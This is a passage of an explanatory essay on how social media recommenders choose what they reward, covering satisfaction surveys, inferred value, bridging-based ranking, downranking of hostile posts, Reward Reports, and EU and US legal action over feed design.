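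Users' choices can't be the whole explanation, however, because when Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted, the political tweets did worse by that standard. People do respond to hostile posts, but a designer chose a reward function that treats those responses as a reason to show more such posts.

The effect of the reward is harder to separate from the effects of the interface and the pool of posts. X's algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, while the chronological feed contained only followed accounts. The two feeds therefore differed in the source of their posts as well as the order, and a feed that drew on strangers' posts might contain more angry posts under any reward. The lasting effect on X also depended on a one-tap follow button and on users' decisions to press it.

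The rightward shift on X is weaker evidence about engagement rewards in general. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. The effects can also depend on the platform's users. Dolan (2025) describes, in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, a study of seven platforms in which people tended to engage more with news that matched their platform's dominant politics. The same reward function could therefore promote conservative posts on one platform and liberal posts on another, without containing a term for either.

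Comparisons between engagement-ranked and chronological feeds probably understate the effect of the reward. If years of engagement ranking have led people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in both feeds, and the comparison misses that part of the effect. It also misses any effect ranking has had on which accounts people follow. Nobody has measured how large the missing part is.

Stronger evidence about the reward comes from changing only the ranking, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Researchers have since re-ranked feeds for social aims, as in the experiment described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). These tests mostly leave out how creators respond, since creators have little reason to change their style for the few readers in an experiment. To measure that response,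 a platform would have to change the reward for most of a creator's audience at once, for example across a whole language community, and compare that community with similar ones that kept the old reward.

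## Rewards designed for satisfaction and social aims

A platform that stops rewarding outrage can instead reward user satisfaction, which it can measure by asking users or infer from what they do. It can also pursue a social aim directly, by favouring content that opposing groups both approve of or by moving hostile posts down the feed.

### Asking users

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google recommender whose reward depends partly on surveys. Live tests of the recommender had begun by 2021, when a workshop version of the paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, mentioned them.

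The service asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale of one to five. In more than two million answers, people who had finished the same share of an item gave very different ratings, so the survey provides information that viewing time doesn't. But only about 2% of users respond, and for each engagement record with a rating, there are thousands without one.

To fill the gap, a second network predicts the chance that a given user would rate a given item four or five, which the company's user studies had found to mean satisfied. The system then multiplies the usual engagement reward *e* by this predicted chance *p*, or by zero if the chance is too low:

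$$r = \begin{cases} e \times p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an invented example where the engagement reward is minutes watched, ten minutes on a video with a *p* of 0.7 receives no reward, while four minutes on a video with a *p* of 0.8 receives a reward of 3.2. If the designers added satisfaction to engagement instead, a long enough viewing could make up for any amount of dissatisfaction. Multiplying prevents this, but it also weights satisfaction by time spent. A thunderstorm alert that a reader finishes in ten seconds and would rate five still receives very little reward.

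The researchers tested the new reward for over a month in one of the programs that nominate items for the platform's final ranking. The control version had the same design but rewarded engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five | +0.48% |
| Ratings of one or two | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |

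The last two rows are weaker evidence because they depend on another model's predictions of survey answers. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because the satisfaction network was not trained on them. When the team multiplied by *p* without a cut-off, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfied engagement did not rise significantly.

### Who answers the survey

Most of the ratings were high, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to respond when they liked the item. Suppose 1,000 people were satisfied with a video and 1,000 were not. If 3% of the satisfied viewers respond and 1% of the others do, the service receives 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones. The response rate is 2%, as at Google, and the video appears to have satisfied 75% of its viewers, when it actually satisfied 50%.

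The researchers gave unsatisfied answers three to five times as much weight in training, so that the network would not predict that everyone was happy. They then adjusted its predictions to match the proportions in the real answers. In the example, that adjustment would bring the estimate back to 75%, because the dissatisfied people who stayed silent are still missing from those answers.

If survey scores were inflated equally for every video, the ranking would not change, and the team could allow for the inflation when choosing the cut-off. Inflation does more harm when some audiences are more likely to respond than others. A creator with devoted fans may get an inflated score because her fans fill in surveys more often than her casual viewers do.

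People also use rating scales differently. The network predicted survey answers about as well from the user's history and context alone as from the item, its creator and the time spent on it, so it may partly be predicting how generously a person rates. A user who rarely gives more than three would have few predictions above 0.75, so most of her viewing would earn no reward and the policy would learn little from it. Although the service surveys everyone at the same rate, its reward could still give more weight to users who rate generously.

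Users rate one item at a time in the survey, which assumes that satisfaction can be measured item by item. However, a user can rate each of thirty videos four out of five and still regret spending the evening watching them.

### Inferring value from one trusted response

Another approach infers what users' ordinary responses mean instead of using surveys. The meaning of a reply is particularly uncertain on X. In the study of X's feed that 404 Media covered, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were the interactions in which people's values diverged from those expressed in the posts.

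In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt (2021) treat value as a hidden variable that affects many visible user responses. They interpret these responses with the help of an anchor, which is one response whose meaning they trust. On Twitter, the anchor was whether a user chose to see less of a certain kind of content.

A simplified version shows how this works. Assume that people press "see less often" only on posts they don't value. Assume also that, among posts a person doesn't value, pressing the button is unrelated to her other responses. The posts on which people press it then show how people respond to unvalued posts in general, and Bayes' rule gives

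$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{reply}) = \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{pressed}) \; P(\text{not valued})}{P(\text{reply})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of all posts are unvalued, and that users reply to 2% of all posts but to 6% of those on which they press the button. The chance that a post with a reply is unvalued is then 0.06 × 0.2 / 0.02, or 60%. If users like 5% of all posts but only 1% of those on which they press the button, the chance that a liked post is unvalued is 4%. Compared with the 20% base rate, a reply therefore makes it more likely that a post is unvalued and a like makes it less likely, although nobody has set a response weight for either.

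The second assumption is less likely to hold. Furious users may both reply and press the button, while bored users do neither. The 6% would then describe only furious users, and the calculation would make replies look worse than they are. The calculation also needs a source for the 20%, such as a survey.

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied their model to data from millions of Twitter users and judged qualitatively how well it captured value. That is a reasonable check on a measure, but it doesn't show that people are better off with a feed ranked by it. The designer also has to make her judgement explicit, because she must say what she means by value before she can choose an anchor. If the anchor is a request to see less, a post counts as valued roughly when it doesn't annoy people, which is a lower standard than their being glad to have read it.

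### Pleased, indifferent or displeased

Users also express the same reaction in different ways, so one user's reply may mean what another's like means. Maghakian and colleagues address this with interaction-grounded learning, in which the algorithm receives users' responses but never a reward. It infers from each response whether the user was pleased (1), indifferent (0) or displeased (−1).

The learner first uses a user's response to guess which item she was shown. Scrolling past is weak evidence, because she scrolls past most items. But if she sends hearts only to pictures of dogs, a heart makes it much more probable that the picture showed a dog. When a response more than doubles the probability of the item that was shown, the learner concludes that the user was not indifferent.

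The factor of two follows from an assumption that users are indifferent more than half the time when items are chosen in a fixed, undiscerning way, such as at random. Let *x* be the user, *a* the item, *y* the response and *r* her hidden attitude. If *y* is a sign of indifference, then

$$P(a \mid y, x) = \frac{P(r{=}0 \mid a, x)\,P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a'} P(r{=}0 \mid a', x)\,P(a' \mid x)} \le 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

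The numerator can't exceed *P*(*a* | *x*), and the denominator is more than a half, so an indifferent response can at most double an item's probability.

This step doesn't distinguish pleasure from displeasure, since both depend on the item, so the designer has to name a response that a pleased user never gives, such as a dislike. The method also assumes that a response reveals the attitude behind it without error, and that each user expresses an attitude the same way whatever the content. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that the content can also affect real responses.

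They tested the method on records of millions of interactions with an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. The recommender's existing reward combined several user responses and had been tuned by hand by engineers. The new method did about as well, with no clear difference in clicks, likes or dislikes. In a separate comparison against a common baseline, dislikes were 8% lower with the inferred reward and 31% higher with a reward for clicks alone. The method can therefore replace much of the hand-tuning, but there is no sign that it serves users better than a carefully hand-tuned reward.

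A version with only two attitudes, pleased and not pleased, increased dislikes by 34%. Dislikes are rare and depend heavily on the item, just as likes do, so the learner misclassified them as signs that the user was pleased.

Choosing which signal to treat as definitely negative involves a judgement about users. Maghakian and colleagues chose the angry reaction in a simulation with Facebook news posts. But a reader who reacts angrily to a report on corruption may be glad to have read it, and a recommender that treats her anger as dissatisfaction with the report would show her fewer like it.

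### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, the programme on X in which volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. It began at Twitter under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Birdwatch*, modelled the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

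$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and *i_u* is how generous the rater is. The product *f_u f_n* is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and the system uses it to decide which notes to show. The system estimates viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without asking raters which party they support.

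In a hypothetical example, 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. If all raters are equally generous and each camp shares one viewpoint, ranking by *i_n* amounts to ranking by the average of the two camps' approval rates.

| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | Average of the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | **74%** | 50% |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | **60%** |
| R | 10% | 95% | 27% | 52.5% |

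A simple vote would choose P, which the larger camp loves and the smaller one rejects. Bridging chooses Q.

Suppose R is the accurate note and corrects a rumour that most of the larger camp believes. A vote would rank R last, while bridging ranks it second, behind Q. The smaller camp can block the note the larger camp favours, but it can't get an accurate note shown if the larger camp rejects it.

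A minority that doesn't align with either camp does worse. If the only people who recognise an error are the 5% of each camp who know some statistics, a note correcting it gets 5% approval from both sides, and adjusting for viewpoint doesn't help. A small religious group objecting to a law that both main parties support has the same problem. Agreement between political opponents is decent evidence that a note isn't partisan, but they can still share a mistake.

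### Moving hostile posts down

Chenyan Jia and colleagues, in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, proposed scoring posts directly for a social harm. Their scale has eight parts, taken from earlier research on threats to democracy:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
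- opposition to cooperation between parties
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A language model counts how many of eight kinds of hostility each political post expresses. A designer could subtract a multiple of this count from the post's engagement score, but would have to decide how many likes offset each kind of hostility.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a threshold instead of setting how much engagement to trade for less animosity. If a post expressed at least four of eight antidemocratic or partisan attitudes, a browser extension moved it far down the user's feed on X, regardless of how much engagement X expected. The threshold is also a judgement, because it counts opposition to cooperation between parties as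 heavily as support for violence, and it leaves a post in place if it endorses violence but expresses none of the other seven attitudes.

The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, recruited that summer, who used X and saw at least some politics there. Participants had their normal feeds for three days. For the following week, some saw fewer hostile posts, some saw more, and control groups saw no change. Warmth, anger and sadness in the table are on scales from 0 to 100, and the changes are relative to the controls.

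| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The results went in opposite directions, which is strong evidence that such posts affect how people feel about the other party. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the first group's warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, but they measured warmth right after a single week and don't know how long the changes lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

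The preprint reports no significant drop in engagement. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These rates are 16% and 38% lower, but the study was too small to tell whether the differences were real. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports a slight drop in engagement.

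In an exploratory analysis, people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A feed might therefore show less hostility while keeping most of the engagement that political posts bring.

### Five rankers for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared several social aims in a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose new ranking algorithms, chose three by peer review and added two of their own. They tested all five through a browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows each algorithm's effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

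| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from type | not significant |
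| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources across the spectrum | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. All five estimates were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than the same agreement across five separate experiments, because every ranker was compared with the same control group. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three of them, so a result at the 5% level needs some caution.

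Of the five rankers, Diverse Approval is the closest to Community Notes. It had no significant effect on polarisation, and it was the only one that reduced time on X. Community Notes gets its authority from ratings by real people, but Diverse Approval used a language model to predict what an average Democrat and an average Republican would value, so the result is weak evidence about ranking by real approval from both sides.

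Across all five rankers, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 points measure only warmth towards the other party. The gap also shrinks when people feel less warmly towards their own party, which accounts for some of the change in the longer experiment. Someone who comes to dislike both parties equally would therefore count as less polarised.

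Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform can sometimes benefit society without losing business. The increase on X supports that inference, with two reservations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed any phone use by people who switched devices because they disliked the altered feed. People may also spend longer on a feed because they have to scroll further to find what they came for.

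Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Add News was among the best rankers at reducing polarisation but among the worst for experience, so a designer would have to weigh lower polarisation against a worse experience.

### The objection from paternalism

A critic could object that users never asked the platform to improve their feelings about the other party. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% had noticed nothing. These participants had agreed to be in a study, but users of a platform that adopted the same ranking might never know that it was changing their political attitudes.

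Stanford University (2025) emphasises that the researchers removed no posts, and Jia told Northeastern University that the team had been cautious about this because of "censorship concerns". The distinction between downranking and removal has some value, since a determined reader could still scroll down to a post. But participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts, and for an author who wants an audience, that is not very different from removal.

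A better reply is that the existing feed also changes people. The experiment made participants colder towards the other party by showing them more hostile posts, and ranking by engagement can have the same effect without anyone intending it. This rebuts the claim that ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular replacement is right.

Designers who build a social aim into a reward function have to defend the aim itself. Stray and colleagues argue that hostility between parties weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence, though they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for this. In their own experiment, they found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy between groups, but general social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

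Warmer feelings are also not always an improvement. If one party really were trying to overturn an election, its opponents would have good reason to be angry, and their posts might well express animosity, distrust and refusal to cooperate. A scale that applies the same standards to both parties would still move those posts down, favouring calm posts over accusations even when the accusations are true.

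Some social aims are easier to defend. Few users would object to a feed that helps them get their facts right, and an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* suggests that feeds can do this. It is not easy, however, and Add News, which was meant to inform people, had no significant effect on how much they knew about the news.

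Designers who use surveys or inferred value largely avoid the charge of paternalism because they defer to the user. But the Twitter audit showed that a feed built from what readers said they wanted can remove their opponents' views. Respecting each user's wishes and improving public debate can therefore require different feeds. A designer who chooses between them makes the same sort of decision as one who chooses which preference shifts count as safe.

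### The objection from gaming

The other common objection is that any measure stops working once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Clickbait made clicks a bad measure, and every replacement gives creators a new target. A creator can ask her fans to give five stars if a survey appears. A political account can learn to put an insult inside a touching personal story so that a compassion classifier moves the post up.

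Bridging is open to attack by people who pose as their opponents. In the Community Notes example, suppose 30 of the 80 raters in the larger camp spend a few weeks rating as the smaller camp does, until the system places them there. If they then all approve note P, the smaller camp's apparent approval rises from 10% to 64%, and P's average rises to 77%, well ahead of Q. Until then, however, the infiltrators have to help the other side's notes, which people who buy fake likes don't have to do.

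The experiments were too small to make creators adapt, so none of them could test for gaming. Stray and colleagues hope that politicians and journalists would write more constructively if a whole platform rewarded it. That depends on whether writing constructively is easier than getting a language model to rate unconstructive writing as constructive.

The recommender can also exploit a measure without any action by creators. A policy trained on predicted satisfaction will tend to select items for which the prediction is too high. The learner with two attitudes similarly treated dislikes as success.

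In that case, the researchers noticed because they counted dislikes separately. Google's team likewise looked at likes and dismissals, which its satisfaction network had not been trained on. Keeping some measures out of the reward is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. But a measure stops being an independent check if the company also uses it to choose between versions.

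## Who chooses the reward and who can inspect it

Companies usually choose both the reward and the measures they check it against, and they do so privately. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff at Google, Meta and Spotify, gives one of the fuller accounts of how this works. It relies heavily on its writers' own experience because companies publish so little about the process.

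### From a company goal to a reward

The choice of reward can start with a company-wide target. YouTube set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day and reached it. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues say they think work on the recommendation algorithm was an important reason, since over 70% of views came from recommended videos.

That goal contains a judgement about users before any engineer writes a reward. A billion people watching for an hour each would meet it, and so would 250 million people watching for four hours each. An hour of piano lessons counts the same as an hour the viewer regrets. The goal doesn't set the reward for a single video, but teams will presumably get approval more easily for changes that add hours than for changes that remove them.

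Stray and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its news recommender to show a wider range of political views. A product team first looks into what could go wrong, such as readers rejecting the unfamiliar views. To create a metric, the team might ask paid raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, then train a model to predict their answers. Engineers add the prediction to the ranking and run an A/B test. If variety rises and engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If the company keeps the change, it may add a guardrail that limits how far later changes can reverse it.

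Everyone in that negotiation works for the company. The account also leaves out how somebody first decided that variety matters. Stray and colleagues offer no procedure for making that decision and list how to make it among the field's major open problems.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that would put such decisions on record. It has six sections:

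- **System details:** who runs the system, and when the reward is in force
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the metrics inside the reward, the metrics kept outside it for oversight, and known failures
- **Institutional interface:** who is affected, and how they can contest a decision
- **Implementation:** how the designers built the reward, scaled its terms and collected the data
- **Evaluation:** the tests and the standards the system has to meet
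- **System maintenance:** when to revise the report, which events trigger an early revision, and a change log

The change log records each update and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider it the main difference between a Reward Report and other machine learning documentation, which tends to describe a model at one moment. In their hypothetical report on a motorway traffic system, the designers lengthen the stretch of road that the system plans for from 500 to 800 metres, because the system performs worse on the real road than in simulation. Later, residents complain, and it emerges that the system has been holding up diesel vehicles. The report then lists this as a known failure, adds a measure of diesel traffic and records a new taskforce to represent the drivers.

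Another example covers MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. Users rate films, and the site predicts how they would rate others. According to Lambert and colleagues, the example traces how the system evolved. MovieLens suits the format because Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports for any system whose operators keep updating it with new data, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. But a university research site has little reason to hide what it optimises, so MovieLens can't show whether a commercial platform would fill in the same form candidly.

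The entry below is invented. It covers the news app that chooses between a specialist article, a bland article and an alarming headline.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Help readers find news they are glad to have opened |
| Reward, version 2 | Click 1, non-click 0, inactivity 0 |
| Horizon | One story; later visits don't count |
| Measurement | Inactivity means no response for ten minutes, whatever the reason |
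| Kept outside the reward | A monthly survey on whether stories were worth opening |
| Known failure | Headlines that hide the story get clicks from readers who regret them |
| People affected | Readers, journalists, and people who have stopped using the app |
| Recourse | Readers can ask the editor to review the reward |
| Triggers for review | A five-point fall in the survey score, or a request from the readers' panel |
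| Change log | Version 1 scored inactivity as −1 and chose the alarming headline, with 25% clicks and no inactivity. Version 2 chooses the specialist article, with 30% clicks and 10% inactivity. The editor accepted the extra inactivity. |

The three numbers take up one line, and most of the other lines contain judgements that nobody could infer from those numbers. Anyone who compares the first two lines can ask why an app meant to make readers glad rewards clicks. The change log also names the person who decided that losing the attention of one reader in ten was acceptable.

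Outsiders would struggle to infer this information from what the app shows. The app picks the specialist article whether a non-click is worth slightly less or slightly more than inactivity, so an auditor who saw only the article couldn't tell whether the company treats a non-click as a small harm or a small success. Seeing the app choose among more stories would narrow the range of possible values, but on a real service each user also sees a different feed.

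A company could still fill in a Reward Report with bland phrases. Gilbert and colleagues therefore argue in their white paper that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups should use the reports, and that third parties should be able to audit the design choices and challenge them in court.

### What the Digital Services Act discloses

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general legal duty of this kind. Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them.

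Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU, have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests). Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their service every year, including risks to mental health and public debate, and how the recommender's design contributes to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

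These duties do not require a company to publish its reward function. A platform could state that viewing time is its most important criterion because it indicates interest, without disclosing a weight, a discount factor or the value it assigns to a user leaving. The option without profiling lets users avoid personalisation but not necessarily engagement ranking. For example, a feed that shows everyone the videos with the most total viewing time uses no profiles but still rewards viewing time.

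The risk assessment should reveal more, since it is hard to explain how a recommender creates risks without describing what it optimises. But companies can remove confidential information before publishing the assessment. The European Commission, which enforces these duties on very large platforms, can learn about a reward that the public never sees, because Article 40 lets it demand more information, including an explanation of a recommender's design, logic and testing.

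In one case, the European Commission has proposed changing which user responses a recommender counts. On 6 November 2026, it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed, summarised in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer. In a weighted formula, that would mean setting the weight on viewing time to zero and raising the weights on stated preferences.

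The proposal might not achieve its purpose. The Commission itself says that likes also lead to more of the same, so the loop could continue without data on viewing time. Data on explicit preferences is also much scarcer, and TikTok would have very little information about a user who never likes or rejects anything.

### Legal action over addictive design

The Commission's finding against TikTok is preliminary. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* says TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while a board of national regulators gives its opinion. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which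 would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

ČT24 lists two other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, one in February on addictive design and one in July on the protection of minors. The advertising part of the case, which did not concern addictive design, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company.

Meta is at the same stage. In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily concluded that the design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the Act (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). In February, it took the earlier step of opening formal proceedings against the shopping site Shein, over features such as points for user activity. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes the Shein case and points out that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, which the companies will probably use in their defence. As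 of the start of December 2026, the Commission appears to have made no final decision on addictive design against any platform.

American courts have gone further, though mostly through settlements. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (*Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, NewsRadio WFLA, 2026), so a higher court could still reverse it.

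The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) covers the next Los Angeles case, in which two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use. They settled with TikTok, YouTube and then Meta, which left Snap as the only defendant expected to go to trial. In August, Meta had also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and to change Instagram and Facebook. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube reaching similar agreements, and that Florida rejected the deal as too small.

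These settlements end claims without a court deciding whether the claims were true, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Morris, citing Bloomberg, reports about 9,800 pending injury cases, all of which are still allegations. The Los Angeles verdict comes closest to a judgement on feed design, but a jury awarding damages for negligence doesn't say what the platform should have optimised instead.

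### Who should decide

The simplest option is to let the company choose the reward. It has the data, can run experiments, and can reverse a bad change within days, but it also earns money from some of the outcomes it would be judging. People who are harmed by the reward but aren't customers, such as someone harassed by the feed's users, have no part in the negotiation that Stray and colleagues describe.

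Letting users choose for themselves avoids having anyone decide for everyone else. Stray and colleagues cite research in which people with more control were more satisfied with their recommendations. But most people don't use the controls they have. Many don't know the controls exist or what they do, and others find them difficult or see no point in them. A prominent control can get more use. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, about a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, which was not the default.

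Satisfaction with a control is also poor evidence that it works. In one study that Stray and colleagues cite, users were more satisfied even though the controls had random effects. The Commission found that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not change the feed, because the algorithm puts viewing time first, according to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops*. Suppose that pressing the button takes 5 points off a topic's score and each minute of viewing adds 1. A user who presses it and then watches six more minutes of the videos that keep appearing has raised the topic's score by a point. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says its users have direct control, but outsiders can't tell who is right without the weights.

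Controls also can't deal with effects on other people, because a user may set her feed to favour insults aimed at a minority and get what she wants.

Regulators can take such effects into account, and they can bind every large platform at once, so that no company loses users by acting alone. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding rules because the leading platforms share the same harmful design. However, Stray and colleagues point out that risk-based law considers only harms, not the benefits a recommender could provide but doesn't, and usually applies after a system has been built. A regulator could instead set targets for particular metrics, as environmental regulators do for pollution. It would then have to decide what level of political variety, for example, is acceptable, and no single set of metrics would suit both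 a music service and a news app.

The remaining option is to ask a panel of the people affected. Stray and colleagues mention proposals for "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies, and one working system that incorporated a panel's views. It matched surplus food from supermarkets with volunteer drivers and food banks, and representatives of the groups involved helped define how it ranked the matches.

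A panel could choose between the news app's stories without understanding reward functions, by comparing how 100 readers respond to each one. If its members preferred the specialist article to the alarming headline, they would be accepting 10 more inactive readers in exchange for 5 more clicks and 15 fewer non-clicks. If they also preferred it to the bland article, the value of a non-click would have to lie between −1/4 and 1/3 of a click, with inactivity at 0. That range excludes both of the reward schemes that went wrong in the app.

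Somebody still has to choose the panel and the questions. Stray and colleagues held a workshop to help draw up their list of values. Of the 29 participants who gave their background beforehand, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities, and almost everyone at the workshop lived in the United States. A panel of teenagers, or of people in Myanmar, might have produced a different list. Stray and colleagues stress that no voting system is neutral, because someone has to decide whose votes count and which rights a majority can't override.

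These answers can be combined. A panel could choose between outcomes, the company could find a reward that produces them, and a regulator could check that the reward does so. That would cost more than leaving every step to the product team, so it makes most sense for the few services that reach a large share of the population.

### Objections from the companies

Platforms warn that people will game a reward once they know it, and the marketing advice that followed X's release of its response weights shows that the risk is real. But secrecy only slows gaming, because creators learn what a feed rewards by watching which posts do well. Much of the information in a Reward Report, such as who approved a change or which survey result would trigger a review, would also help a spammer little. Where exact numbers would help attackers, a company could show the numbers to an auditor and publish only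 the reasons for them.

Publishing a platform's reward would not reveal enough trade secrets for rivals to copy the platform. To rebuild YouTube from its goal of a billion hours of daily watch time, they would also need its videos, user records and trained models. For the same reason, the public would learn less from the reward alone than it might expect. Stray and colleagues note that production code is enormous and reveals little without the data it runs on, and that even aggregated user data raises privacy problems. They discuss change logs as one way around this. A log would record what the company was trying to achieve, what evidence it had and what it changed. Some civil society groups have already asked platforms for one.

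The most serious objection to regulating what a feed may reward is free expression, because such rules also affect what people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. The court left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that says its feed only ranks posts by engagement and expresses no views may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that acknowledges using editorial judgement.

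What the rule covers also matters. An order to stop counting viewing time applies equally to every opinion, though it would still change which videos succeed. An order to reward "constructive" political posts would give officials a say in which criticism of the government people read. A duty to disclose leaves the choice of reward with the company and is easier to defend than either order. Officials could still use what they learn to pressure a platform privately.
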